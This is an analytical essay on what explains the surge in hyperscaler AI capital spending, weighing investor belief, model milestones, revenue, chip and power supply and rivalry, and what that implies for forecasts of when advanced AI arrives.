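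Other prominent people were warning of trouble by the autumn of 2025. Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley's wealth management business, was "very concerned" that AI companies were financing one another and that so few companies dominated the market. The bond investor Jeffrey Gundlach called the boom "a mania". Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thought a catastrophic market and economic crisis was more likely than at any time in the past 20 years. Hyperscaler capex roughly doubled over the following year, which shows that spending could keep growing despite their doubts. It doesn't prove them wrong, since a crisis can come late.

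Stories about individuals are weak evidence, partly because writers choose them after the fact. Suppose 100 commentators each have a 20% chance of changing their mind in a given year, for unrelated reasons. About 20 will do so, enough for an article about a wave of conversions or reversals. A fair test would list everyone who had published an opinion by a fixed date, such as June 2024, check their views every six months, and weight them by the money they control or influence. Damodaran, who mainly teaches and writes, would then count for much less than the head of a large bond fund.

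### How many investors expect AGI?

BofA's survey apparently has no question about AGI, so it doesn't measure how many managers believe in it. The closest results concern ordinary business benefits. In November 2025, 43% of managers said that widespread productivity gains from AI would be the best news for markets in 2026. A manager who expects only better office software could give that answer.

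Their other forecasts were also fairly conventional. In August 2026 a net 37% expected company profits to grow by at least 10% over the next year, and a net 14% expected the economy to strengthen. In November, 36% expected shares outside the United States to do best in 2027, while 24% chose American shares and 17% chose gold. Most people who thought AI would soon do nearly all cognitive work would presumably expect something more dramatic, though perhaps not within a year. They might also think American share prices already reflected that prospect.

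AGI belief is therefore probably uncommon among these managers, but this is a guess from indirect answers. If it is right, the boom has so far depended mostly on commercial belief, at least among shareholders, and disappointing profits could turn these investors against AI even if the technology was advancing quickly. Investors who have never seriously considered AGI may also hold a large amount of money, and if they came to believe in it, they could set off a much bigger wave of investment than any so far.

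## Do technical milestones, revenue or supply explain the spending better?

Fund managers' views on AI have shifted back and forth since 2024 while capital spending has kept rising, so those views explain little of the rise. Better AI models, growing sales, rivalry between the builders, and the supply of chips and power could each explain more of it. Each explanation implies something about dates and amounts that can be checked.

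### Spending after the main model releases

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Together, the five largest hyperscalers spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022, which seems to be evidence against the idea that milestones drive spending. But the change varied by company. The table shows each company's capex growth, calculated from figures in Wachter and Wachter.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) |
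|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −17% | 57% | 59% | 52% |
| Alphabet | 3% | 66% | 72% | 98% |
| Microsoft (year to June) | 17% | 57% | 48% | not comparable |
| Meta | −10% | 39% | 85% | 88% |
| Oracle (year to May) | 80% | −22% | 200% | 210% |

Without Amazon, total capex rose from $91 billion in 2022 to $97 billion in 2023. Amazon's capex includes warehouses and delivery centres, so its fall may have been unrelated to AI. The companies could also have moved money from ordinary computing to AI chips without spending more in total.

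Construction time explains some of the delay. Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of a training campus, and companies install it last. An executive convinced on the day GPT-4 came out might not have paid most of the bill until 2024, when capex rose by 51%.

The same delay makes it harder to attribute spending to later milestones. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its models to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Much of the spending of early 2025 must have come from decisions that companies had made before that release. Guidance responds faster than capex, but a milestone can still come too late to affect it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a strong coding model, in February 2026, just as the four largest companies were announcing plans to spend about $650 billion that year, so it came too late to shape those plans unless executives had seen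 it early. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025 and could have influenced them.

Oracle's capex surged about a year after Alphabet's and Amazon's. It fell in the year to May 2024, then roughly tripled in each of the next two years. Everyone could see the same models, so a technical milestone alone doesn't explain the difference. Oracle's executives may have become convinced about AI later, or they may have been waiting for large customers such as OpenAI to place orders.

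### A continuous measure of capability

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress on a continuous scale, whereas release dates count every model as an equal step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Most of the tasks involve software.

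| Released | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| By November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours |

The GPT-5 figure comes from METR's results, as quoted by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The next two come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last isn't strictly comparable with the others because it comes from a new set of harder tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

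Capability has grown much faster than spending. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is nearly a sevenfold increase each year. Hyperscaler capex grew by about 70% a year over the same period, on Epoch AI's measure. Each doubling of the horizon therefore went with a rise in capex of

1.7^(131/365) − 1 ≈ 21%

By November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If each doubling still raised capex by 21%, spending should have grown by about 88% in 2026. October guidance implies growth of 74% to 79% on Epoch AI's measure and more than 100% on the companies' published totals. The prediction falls between the two measures, but they are so far apart that many other predictions would also have fitted.

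Even a close match would mean little, because any two series that rise steadily will look related. The measure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates of human working times were consistently wrong.

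Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to do it. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the raw figures exaggerate earlier progress relative to later progress. Correcting for this would slightly strengthen the milestone explanation, since spending also grew faster after 2024.

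### Could one jump in productivity explain it?

Wachter and Wachter's model of a single unexpected jump in AI productivity is the most precise version of the milestone explanation. They date the jump to before 2024. If it multiplies productivity, and therefore the capital that companies want, by a factor of J, spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to

total investment = K₀ × [δ + (J − 1) + 3δJ]

where K₀ is the capital they had before the jump and δ is the share that wears out each year. The terms in brackets cover the first year's replacement of old equipment, the expansion, and three years of replacing the larger stock. With a quarter of equipment wearing out each year, the $155 billion spent in 2022 implies a K₀ of $620 billion. The five companies' actual and expected spending over the four years comes to $2,452 billion, so

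J = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The estimated jump depends on how much of the earlier spending was for AI. If only half of it was, and the other half continued unchanged, the same formula gives a factor of about 4.4. Calculated separately for each company, the factors are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. A jump in a shared technology should not be three times as large for Oracle as for Amazon. The companies may have started from different mixes of AI and other spending, they may expect to win different shares of the market, or some may be more optimistic than others.

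The model's timing is further from the facts. In its simplest form, the model implies that companies would have spent about $1.2 trillion in 2024 and about $420 billion in each of the next three years. They actually spent $226 billion in 2024 and were expected to spend $1.09 trillion in 2027. Wachter and Wachter note that adding the usual costs of rapid expansion would not solve this problem, because investment after a single shock would still slow over time. A single wave of conversion has a similar problem, since its percentage growth can only fall. Repeated jumps in technology, or a single jump followed by years of waiting for chips and power, could produce a surge like the real one.

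The model also cannot show whether belief or technology came first, because the 2.7 figure depends on the assumption that the companies are right. Wachter and Wachter accept that a bubble could produce the same spending.

### What markets do when a new model comes out

Event studies, which measure how prices change around a set of dates, come closer to testing whether milestones change investors' minds. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi studied American government bonds around 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They chose government bonds because they aren't directly tied to AI companies' profits. If investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, they have less reason to save, so yields on safe bonds should rise. Yields should also rise if investors fear that AI will wipe out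 humanity, because savings would then be worthless.

Yields fell instead, by an average of over 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the fall lasted about six weeks. The study compared changes over 15 and 30 trading days on either side of each release with changes around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years. After allowing for the many bonds tested, random dates would produce an effect this large about 4% of the time over the shorter window. Over the longer window the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

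The falls in yields were concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the website Metaculus bringing forward their expected date for AGI. Yields changed little around the 13 releases when forecasters pushed that date back. This suggests that investors were reacting to what the models could do. But the American share market as a whole and Nvidia's shares mostly behaved as they did around random dates.

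Economists disagree about what the falling yields mean. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Neither is an obvious response to good news about AI. Kung and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* gives a more optimistic explanation, in which AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. However, if government bonds alone had become safer, the gap between government and company bond yields should have widened after good news, and if anything it narrowed. Yields could also have fallen because AI enriches people who save a lot, as in Caballero's model.

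Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, questions the pattern itself. Added together, the original estimates implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, a large drop given that those yields averaged about 4.25%. Björkegren added models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases but rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasters' AGI dates closer and those that did not, though the two studies used different lists of models.

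Share prices show a clearer response when companies are compared with each other. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used records of paid AI use from OpenRouter, a service offering more than 400 models. They called a company exposed to AI if its shares tended to rise in weeks when use grew quickly. Over the five days around releases by the leading AI developers, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly significant. The most exposed shares also outperformed by 0.34% a week when there were no such releases, so much of the gain came gradually.

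These studies suggest that milestones change some investors' minds, but the effect on data-centre budgets is probably small. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. A yield 0.1 percentage points lower would save it $30 million a year, compared with capex of $72 billion in 2025. A model release could matter more if it affects whether a lender takes part at all, which average yields can't show.

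### DeepSeek's cheap model and what happened next

In January 2025 a milestone made investors think that companies would need fewer chips. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science questions. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price for o1-preview. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, compared with outside estimates of $79 million for GPT-4. The $5.6 million excluded earlier research and failed experiments, and later analyses raised doubts about DeepSeek's figures.

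Markets barely moved for several days after R1's release. Then, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by roughly $590 billion. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) notes that machine-learning specialists paid attention to R1 immediately, but wider public interest peaked on the 27th, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. Investors could have read about the model a week earlier. They may have needed time to see how people used it, or sold because others were suddenly talking about it.

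| Company or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| American semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | 0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | 1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese developer) | not listed | −35.1% |

Chip buyers lost far less than chip makers, and two of the buyers gained. Shareholders seem to have concluded that AI would become cheaper to build, not that it was useless. The market's response to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, supports this reading. Like R1, Kimi K3 was close to the best models, but it cost far more to use than R1 had. After its release, rival Chinese developers lost the most, not Nvidia. Taboga warns that both periods included company results, and that the second also included renewed fighting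 between the United States and Iran, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either model.

Spending rose after the DeepSeek scare. At the start of 2025, analysts expected hyperscaler capex to grow by about 20%, but Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together increased theirs by 69%, from $175 billion to $295 billion. Demand for AI chips did not fall in the 18 months after DeepSeek released R1, and people used more of both open and closed models.

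Cheaper AI can increase total spending on computing if use grows enough. If the price halves, spending stays the same when use doubles and rises by half when use triples. The chip shareholders who sold in January seem to have assumed a smaller increase in use. Other developers also learned from R1 how to build reasoning models, which use more computing for each answer.

This episode mainly shows that a fall in chip shares is a poor predictor of capex. Spending kept rising as the technology improved, as the milestone explanation predicts, but the episode is a weak test of the conversion hypothesis. The investors who lost confidence were Nvidia's shareholders, who don't pay for data centres. Amazon and Meta do, and their shareholders had not lost confidence. Both companies were also paying out of their own cash at the time.

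### Is the money following sales?

In early 2025 AI sales were too small to justify the spending already under way. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue was therefore about $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while the four largest hyperscalers spent about $114 billion on capex in the same quarter. The hyperscalers have many other customers, but most of the early spending must have been based on expected sales.

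By 2026 the revenue explanation had become stronger. Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew by 48% in the third quarter, and both Microsoft and Amazon reported more demand than they could serve. Alphabet's customers had signed contracts worth $567.7 billion, nearly three years of its capex at the 2026 rate. Borri and colleagues found that AI agents, which carry out several steps and use other software, accounted for almost none of the use on OpenRouter in 2024 but about half by April 2026. Agents use far more computing than simple chats, so this growth alone could justify more data centres. However, OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are more technical than most.

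OpenAI's growth then seems to have stalled. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, barely changed from two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A $70 billion figure that circulated in September caused part of the confusion. Axios later reported that someone had adjusted it to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the two companies' headline revenues are not directly comparable.

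If spending follows revenue, a long plateau at OpenAI should lead to smaller orders and then to smaller capex plans. Two months is too short to tell, and contracts already signed would hide the effect for a while. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, more than it took in. It can meet its commitments to cloud companies only if its sales keep growing or investors keep funding it.

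Some investors in AI developers are also their suppliers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Amazon in both. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports that $8 billion as revenue, and its shareholders may see this as proof of demand, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the developer later finds enough paying users, their payments will support the spending, and an investor who expects that has good reason to make the deal. Until then, the revenue partly reflects the supplier's own belief that those users will come.

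Such orders can be large. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on commitments from OpenAI for 2 gigawatts of computing and from Anthropic for 5. Those 7 gigawatts would cost about $88 billion at their working cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, or about $280 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of about $40 billion per gigawatt. The higher figure is as much as Amazon's entire estimated capex for 2027.

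Chip makers' sales don't settle the question either. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites Nvidia's record quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion from data centres, as evidence that the boom has real support. That revenue is real income for Nvidia, but much of it comes from the hyperscalers' capex. The paper also finds that spending in some parts of the industry has grown faster than the sales it is meant to produce. A better measure of demand would count only what businesses and households outside the AI industry pay.

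### Chips, power, prices and tax

The fairly steady growth of 70% a year that Epoch AI measured is consistent with supply setting the pace of spending, which could also explain the slow start in 2023. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending guidance by $5 billion because of late deliveries, although demand had not weakened. Supply also limited Moonshot AI, which ran short of computing capacity after releasing Kimi K3 and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

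If capex rose in 2026 mainly because chips and memory had become easier to get, their prices should have fallen, but Microsoft reported higher memory and storage costs. Demand must therefore have grown faster than supply, at least for those parts, so easier supply was not the main cause of the surge. Shortages probably limited how quickly spending could rise, and something else made companies want to spend so much.

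Supply may matter more from now on. Wang and Chen cite a supply-based Goldman Sachs model from 2026 in which AI capex rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16% a year. Analysts' forecasts imply that hyperscaler capex will grow 52% in 2027. If actual growth is closer to 16%, a shortage of electricity would explain the shortfall as well as the idea that few sceptics are left to convert.

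American tax law also became more generous during the boom. In July 2025 Congress again let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year, provided they acquired it after 19 January 2025. Under the old rules, a company that bought $100 billion of servers in 2026 could have deducted about $36 billion in the first year. At the 21% federal tax rate, the change cuts its first-year tax bill by about $13 billion. Most of that tax is only delayed, because the company loses the later deductions. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the saving is worth about 2% of the price of the servers. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 2% cut in the cost of capital raises the amount of capital companies want by about 3%.

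This is tiny compared with spending that roughly doubled in a year. The timing doesn't fit either, because capex took off in 2024, when the first-year deduction fell to 60%, from 80% for equipment installed in 2023. The extra cash could still matter to a company whose free cash flow has turned negative, since it reduces how much the company has to borrow.

### Building because rivals build

Competition can raise spending without anyone becoming more optimistic about AI. Wachter and Wachter cite research on races to invent something, in which each firm invests as if it might win most of the prize. Suppose five companies correctly expect the market to eventually support $1 trillion of data centres, but each expects to win 30% of it. Together they will build $1.5 trillion of data centres, 50% more than the market needs, because they have overestimated their own shares.

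The spending figures fit this explanation fairly well. Spending at Meta and Oracle grew fastest after Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had raised their capex sharply, and by early December 2026 none of the four largest companies had announced a cut for 2027. But the same pattern would appear if good news had converted the companies one after another. Checking whether a company raises its guidance soon after a rival does could help separate the two explanations, but the largest companies publish their results within days of each other. They also share customers, suppliers and analysts, so two increases in the same week may have a common cause.

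### Why fifteen quarters and five firms are too few

An economist would normally compare these explanations in one equation, such as

gᵢₜ = aᵢ + b₁mₜ + b₂rᵢₜ + b₃cᵢₜ + b₄sᵢₜ + b₅vₜ + eᵢₜ

where gᵢₜ is the growth of company i's commitments in quarter t and aᵢ is its usual growth. The other variables are technical progress (m), the company's AI revenue (r), its rivals' spending (c), deliveries of chips and power (s), and investors' belief (v), measured from surveys or lending terms. The last term, e, covers everything else. Each b shows how strongly spending responds when one influence changes and the others stay the same.

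From the start of 2023 to September 2026 there were 15 quarters. Responses can take a year or more, so each influence needs to enter with several delays. Five influences with four delays each give 20 unknown numbers, more than the number of quarters. Using all five companies gives 75 observations, but technical progress and investors' mood are the same for every company in a given quarter. If the unexplained parts of the companies' growth have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the 75 observations hold about as much information on those influences as

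75 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 18

independent ones. If unusually high growth also tends to last from one quarter to the next, the number is lower still.

The influences have also moved together. Models improved, revenue grew and rivals spent more in almost every year of the boom. If two influences have a correlation of 0.95, the margin of error on each one's estimated effect is about three times as wide as if they were unrelated. The equation might then fit the data very well without showing which of them mattered.

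Events that change only one influence are better evidence of what drives spending than extra quarters of the same trend. If a factory fire delayed one company's chips, comparing its spending with its rivals' would show the effect of supply, because they would all have the same news about AI and the same investors. If lenders' rules changed for only some borrowers, the difference in how much the two groups built would show how much finance matters. Including smaller data-centre companies, particularly those that depend on outside lenders, would add many more cases.

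It would take many years to answer the question from the trend alone. With 15 independent quarters, the correlation between two series must be at least about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.3 could still matter a great deal to investors, but detecting it reliably would take about 85 quarters, or 21 years.

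## What does this imply for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive?

Fifteen quarters of data can't show what drives AI spending, but anyone forecasting when AGI will arrive still has to guess whether that spending will keep rising. A timeline forecast gives the probability that AI will reach a stated level of ability by each date. Many forecasters assume that AI's ability depends on effective compute, which is the computing power developers use to train AI multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

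### How much difference does spending make?

Effective compute grows when developers spend more, when each dollar buys more computing, or when researchers find methods that need less of it. If these three grow each year by factors of s, h and a, multiplying effective compute by R takes

years = ln R / (ln s + ln h + ln a)

Suppose that AGI needs 1,000 times more effective compute than developers use today. Suppose also that each year spending grows by a factor of 1.7, hardware efficiency by 1.4 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The last figure is in line with Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which reports that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. Developers would then reach the target in 3.5 years. They would take 4.8 years if spending stayed flat, and 5.3 if it halved once and then stayed flat. These numbers are only illustrative, because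 nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs.

In this example, spending accounts for just over a quarter of the growth and algorithms for more than half, so extra spending brings AGI forward less than one might expect. If a wave of converted sceptics doubled spending overnight, and spending then kept growing as before, AGI would arrive about four months sooner. With a tenfold increase, it would arrive 14 months sooner.

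Investment also takes time to add computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer with less than $30 million can rent chips almost immediately, but that a data centre and power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years to build, and a new $300 billion chip factory takes four to five. If sceptical lenders are persuaded in December 2026, their money may add little computing power before the end of 2028.

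### How forecasters have modelled investors

The best-known early forecast of this kind was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimated the computing needed for advanced AI from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, willingness to spend was one of three trends that determined when developers could afford that much computing. In Cotra's forecast, spending grows smoothly regardless of what AI can do. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached about $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, around 2040. After that, it would grow only as fast as the economy.

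In Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, spending speeds up when investors wake up to AI, which happens at 6% automation. Annual growth in the people and equipment devoted to hardware research then rises from about 4% to 17%, while growth in software research rises only from 20% to 25%. The share of the world's chips used by the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling, and global spending on computing doubles every three years. Davidson based these rates partly on how quickly countries had expanded production of semiconductors and wartime munitions. He says the report relies on "hacky assumptions" rather than a model of firms' incentives to invest.

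In the model, investors wake up earlier if the hardest tasks become harder to automate, which is not how any investor would behave. This happens because the code calculates the compute needed for 5% automation from the gap between 20% and 100% automation. With Davidson's preferred gap of 10,000, automating 5% of tasks takes 27 times less effective compute than automating 20%. If full automation is 1,000 times harder and the 20% level stays the same, automating 5% takes 316 times less, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier.

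According to Davidson's summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, 6% of cognitive tasks are worth about $3 trillion a year. AI companies were earning far less than that in 2026. Yet hyperscaler capex had been growing by 70% a year since 2023, compared with the 26% a year implied by a doubling every three years. Comparing revenue with the $3 trillion figure is only a rough test, because Davidson's trigger depends on what AI could automate, whether or not anyone has put it to use. Still, investors seem to have woken up well before AI reached the trigger, acting on what they expected it to do.

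From 2020 to 2025, Cotra and Davidson both came fairly close on spending, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Their large mistake was about algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6 times. Cotra's median date for AGI had been 2053 and Davidson's 2043. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the model gave a date of 2030.

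Forecasters who want to avoid such errors may therefore learn more from studying researchers than from studying investors. But the two are hard to study separately, because investors' money pays for researchers and their experiments. Some algorithmic progress may have surprised forecasters because they did not expect the investment that funded it.

In *GATE* (2025), a later model by Epoch AI, a single imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume, how much to spend on chips and research, and how much to invest in everything else. The planner's goal is to give people the most valuable consumption over time, so it invests early if automation will pay off later, though adjustment costs keep spending from jumping. In the basic version, the planner knows the future. In an optional extension, it is unsure how much computing it takes to automate work and learns from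 results. This uncertainty usually lowers investment.

*GATE* comes closer than the other models to explaining why anyone would spend more. But it assumes a single planner who controls all the world's capital, so it can't show sceptics being converted in stages. A model would need several owners of capital with different doubts and different rules for investing to represent that, and none of these models has them.

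### When algorithms need computing too

In the worked example, algorithms improve at the same pace even when spending stops growing. That is probably too optimistic, because researchers test new methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a standard equation from the economics of research:

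dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the computing that researchers use for experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so halving the growth rate of E eventually halves the growth rate of A.

The table applies this equation to the worked example, with λ set to 1 and β to 0.79. These values give the same threefold yearly improvement while spending keeps growing. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year in every row.

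| Spending | Years to target if algorithms improve 3 times a year regardless | Years to target if algorithms depend on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.7 times a year | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Grows for two years, then stays flat | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Stays flat from the start | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Halves, then stays flat | 5.3 | 9.6 |

If progress in algorithms depends on computing power, an immediate end to spending growth delays AGI by four years instead of just over one. A later end delays it much less, because developers are most of the way there by then. The effect of a reversal among investors therefore depends heavily on how close AGI is when it happens.

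Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to METR's time horizons, using OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing. In those projections, spending growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years instead of four, because more of the remaining progress falls after the slowdown.

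Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. As predicted, time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation. The largest models did slightly worse than the trend, and the researchers did not consider the test decisive.

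Progress since then has broken the pattern. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every 3.6 months by November 2026. If horizons grew in proportion to computing power, the growth rate of computing power should also have nearly doubled. But OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expected about the same for 2026. Either something other than faster growth in computing power sped up progress, or the newer tests exaggerate the change. At the recent pace, the time horizon of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to about 167 hours, a working month, by the autumn of 2027.

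### Developers could use more of the world's chips

A slowdown in total spending need not immediately slow the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest went to uses such as other companies' models and recommendation systems.

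Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's computing and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples. They would hold about 40% of the total after two and a half years and about 80% within five. If the total only doubled each year, they would reach 80% in two years. Their growing share could therefore hide a sharp slowdown in total investment for about two years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

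Developers would have to outbid other users for chips, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had already risen by about 30% that year. Developers can pay with revenue or with investors' money. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A developer whose sales grow that quickly depends less on converting new investors, though few companies can expect to grow that fast.

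### AI that speeds up its own research

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that a change in the growth of training compute did not explain the acceleration, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI helping with research.

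These findings were the main reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, the chance of reaching that speed by November had been less than 4% even under the group's most aggressive model.

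Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and most gave dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. Three of the methods were simple extrapolations of the recent growth in AI's research judgement, the speed-up that staff reported in their own work, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated. None of the three models investors' decisions. They assume that whatever kept the trends going, including money, will continue.

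The group does forecast computing separately. *Compute Forecast*, part of its 2025 scenario AI 2027, projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow 2.25 times a year, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips to 100 million by the end of 2027. That implies roughly 20 million at the end of 2025, which is about what Epoch AI estimates chip makers had sold by then. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected training compute to grow more slowly, and AI progress to slow with it, before counting any help from AI.

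Changes in the AI Futures Project's views about investors explain little of how its forecast dates have moved. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then added AI companies' revenue as one way of estimating how far away automated coding was. Revenue depends partly on customers' belief in AI, but the group preferred a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers.

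AI could speed up research enough to outweigh a complete halt in spending growth. Suppose algorithms in the worked example improved 1.7 times as fast, or about 6.5-fold a year instead of threefold. With flat spending, the target would take 3.1 years, less than the original 3.5. This assumes that a shortage of chips does not slow the research. AI systems that do research need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments, so using them could make developers more dependent on investors.

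If the November forecasts are right, developers will reach the milestone mostly with data centres that already exist or are under construction. Money from newly converted sceptics would arrive too late to help, and even a loss of confidence might not stop developers from reaching it. The conversion hypothesis matters much more if AGI arrives in the 2030s, because someone would have to fund several more years of spending growth.

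### How much more could investors spend?

Nobody has measured how much capital sceptics still hold, and early spending figures are a poor guide to the eventual size of a wave, but the size of the economy does set a limit. Epoch AI expected AI capex of all kinds to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. If the whole world committed the same share of output to AI as Britain did to railways in 1847, the total would be about seven times higher. Spending that grows by 70% a year would reach that level in less than four years, and would equal all the investment in the world, including houses and roads, in about six.

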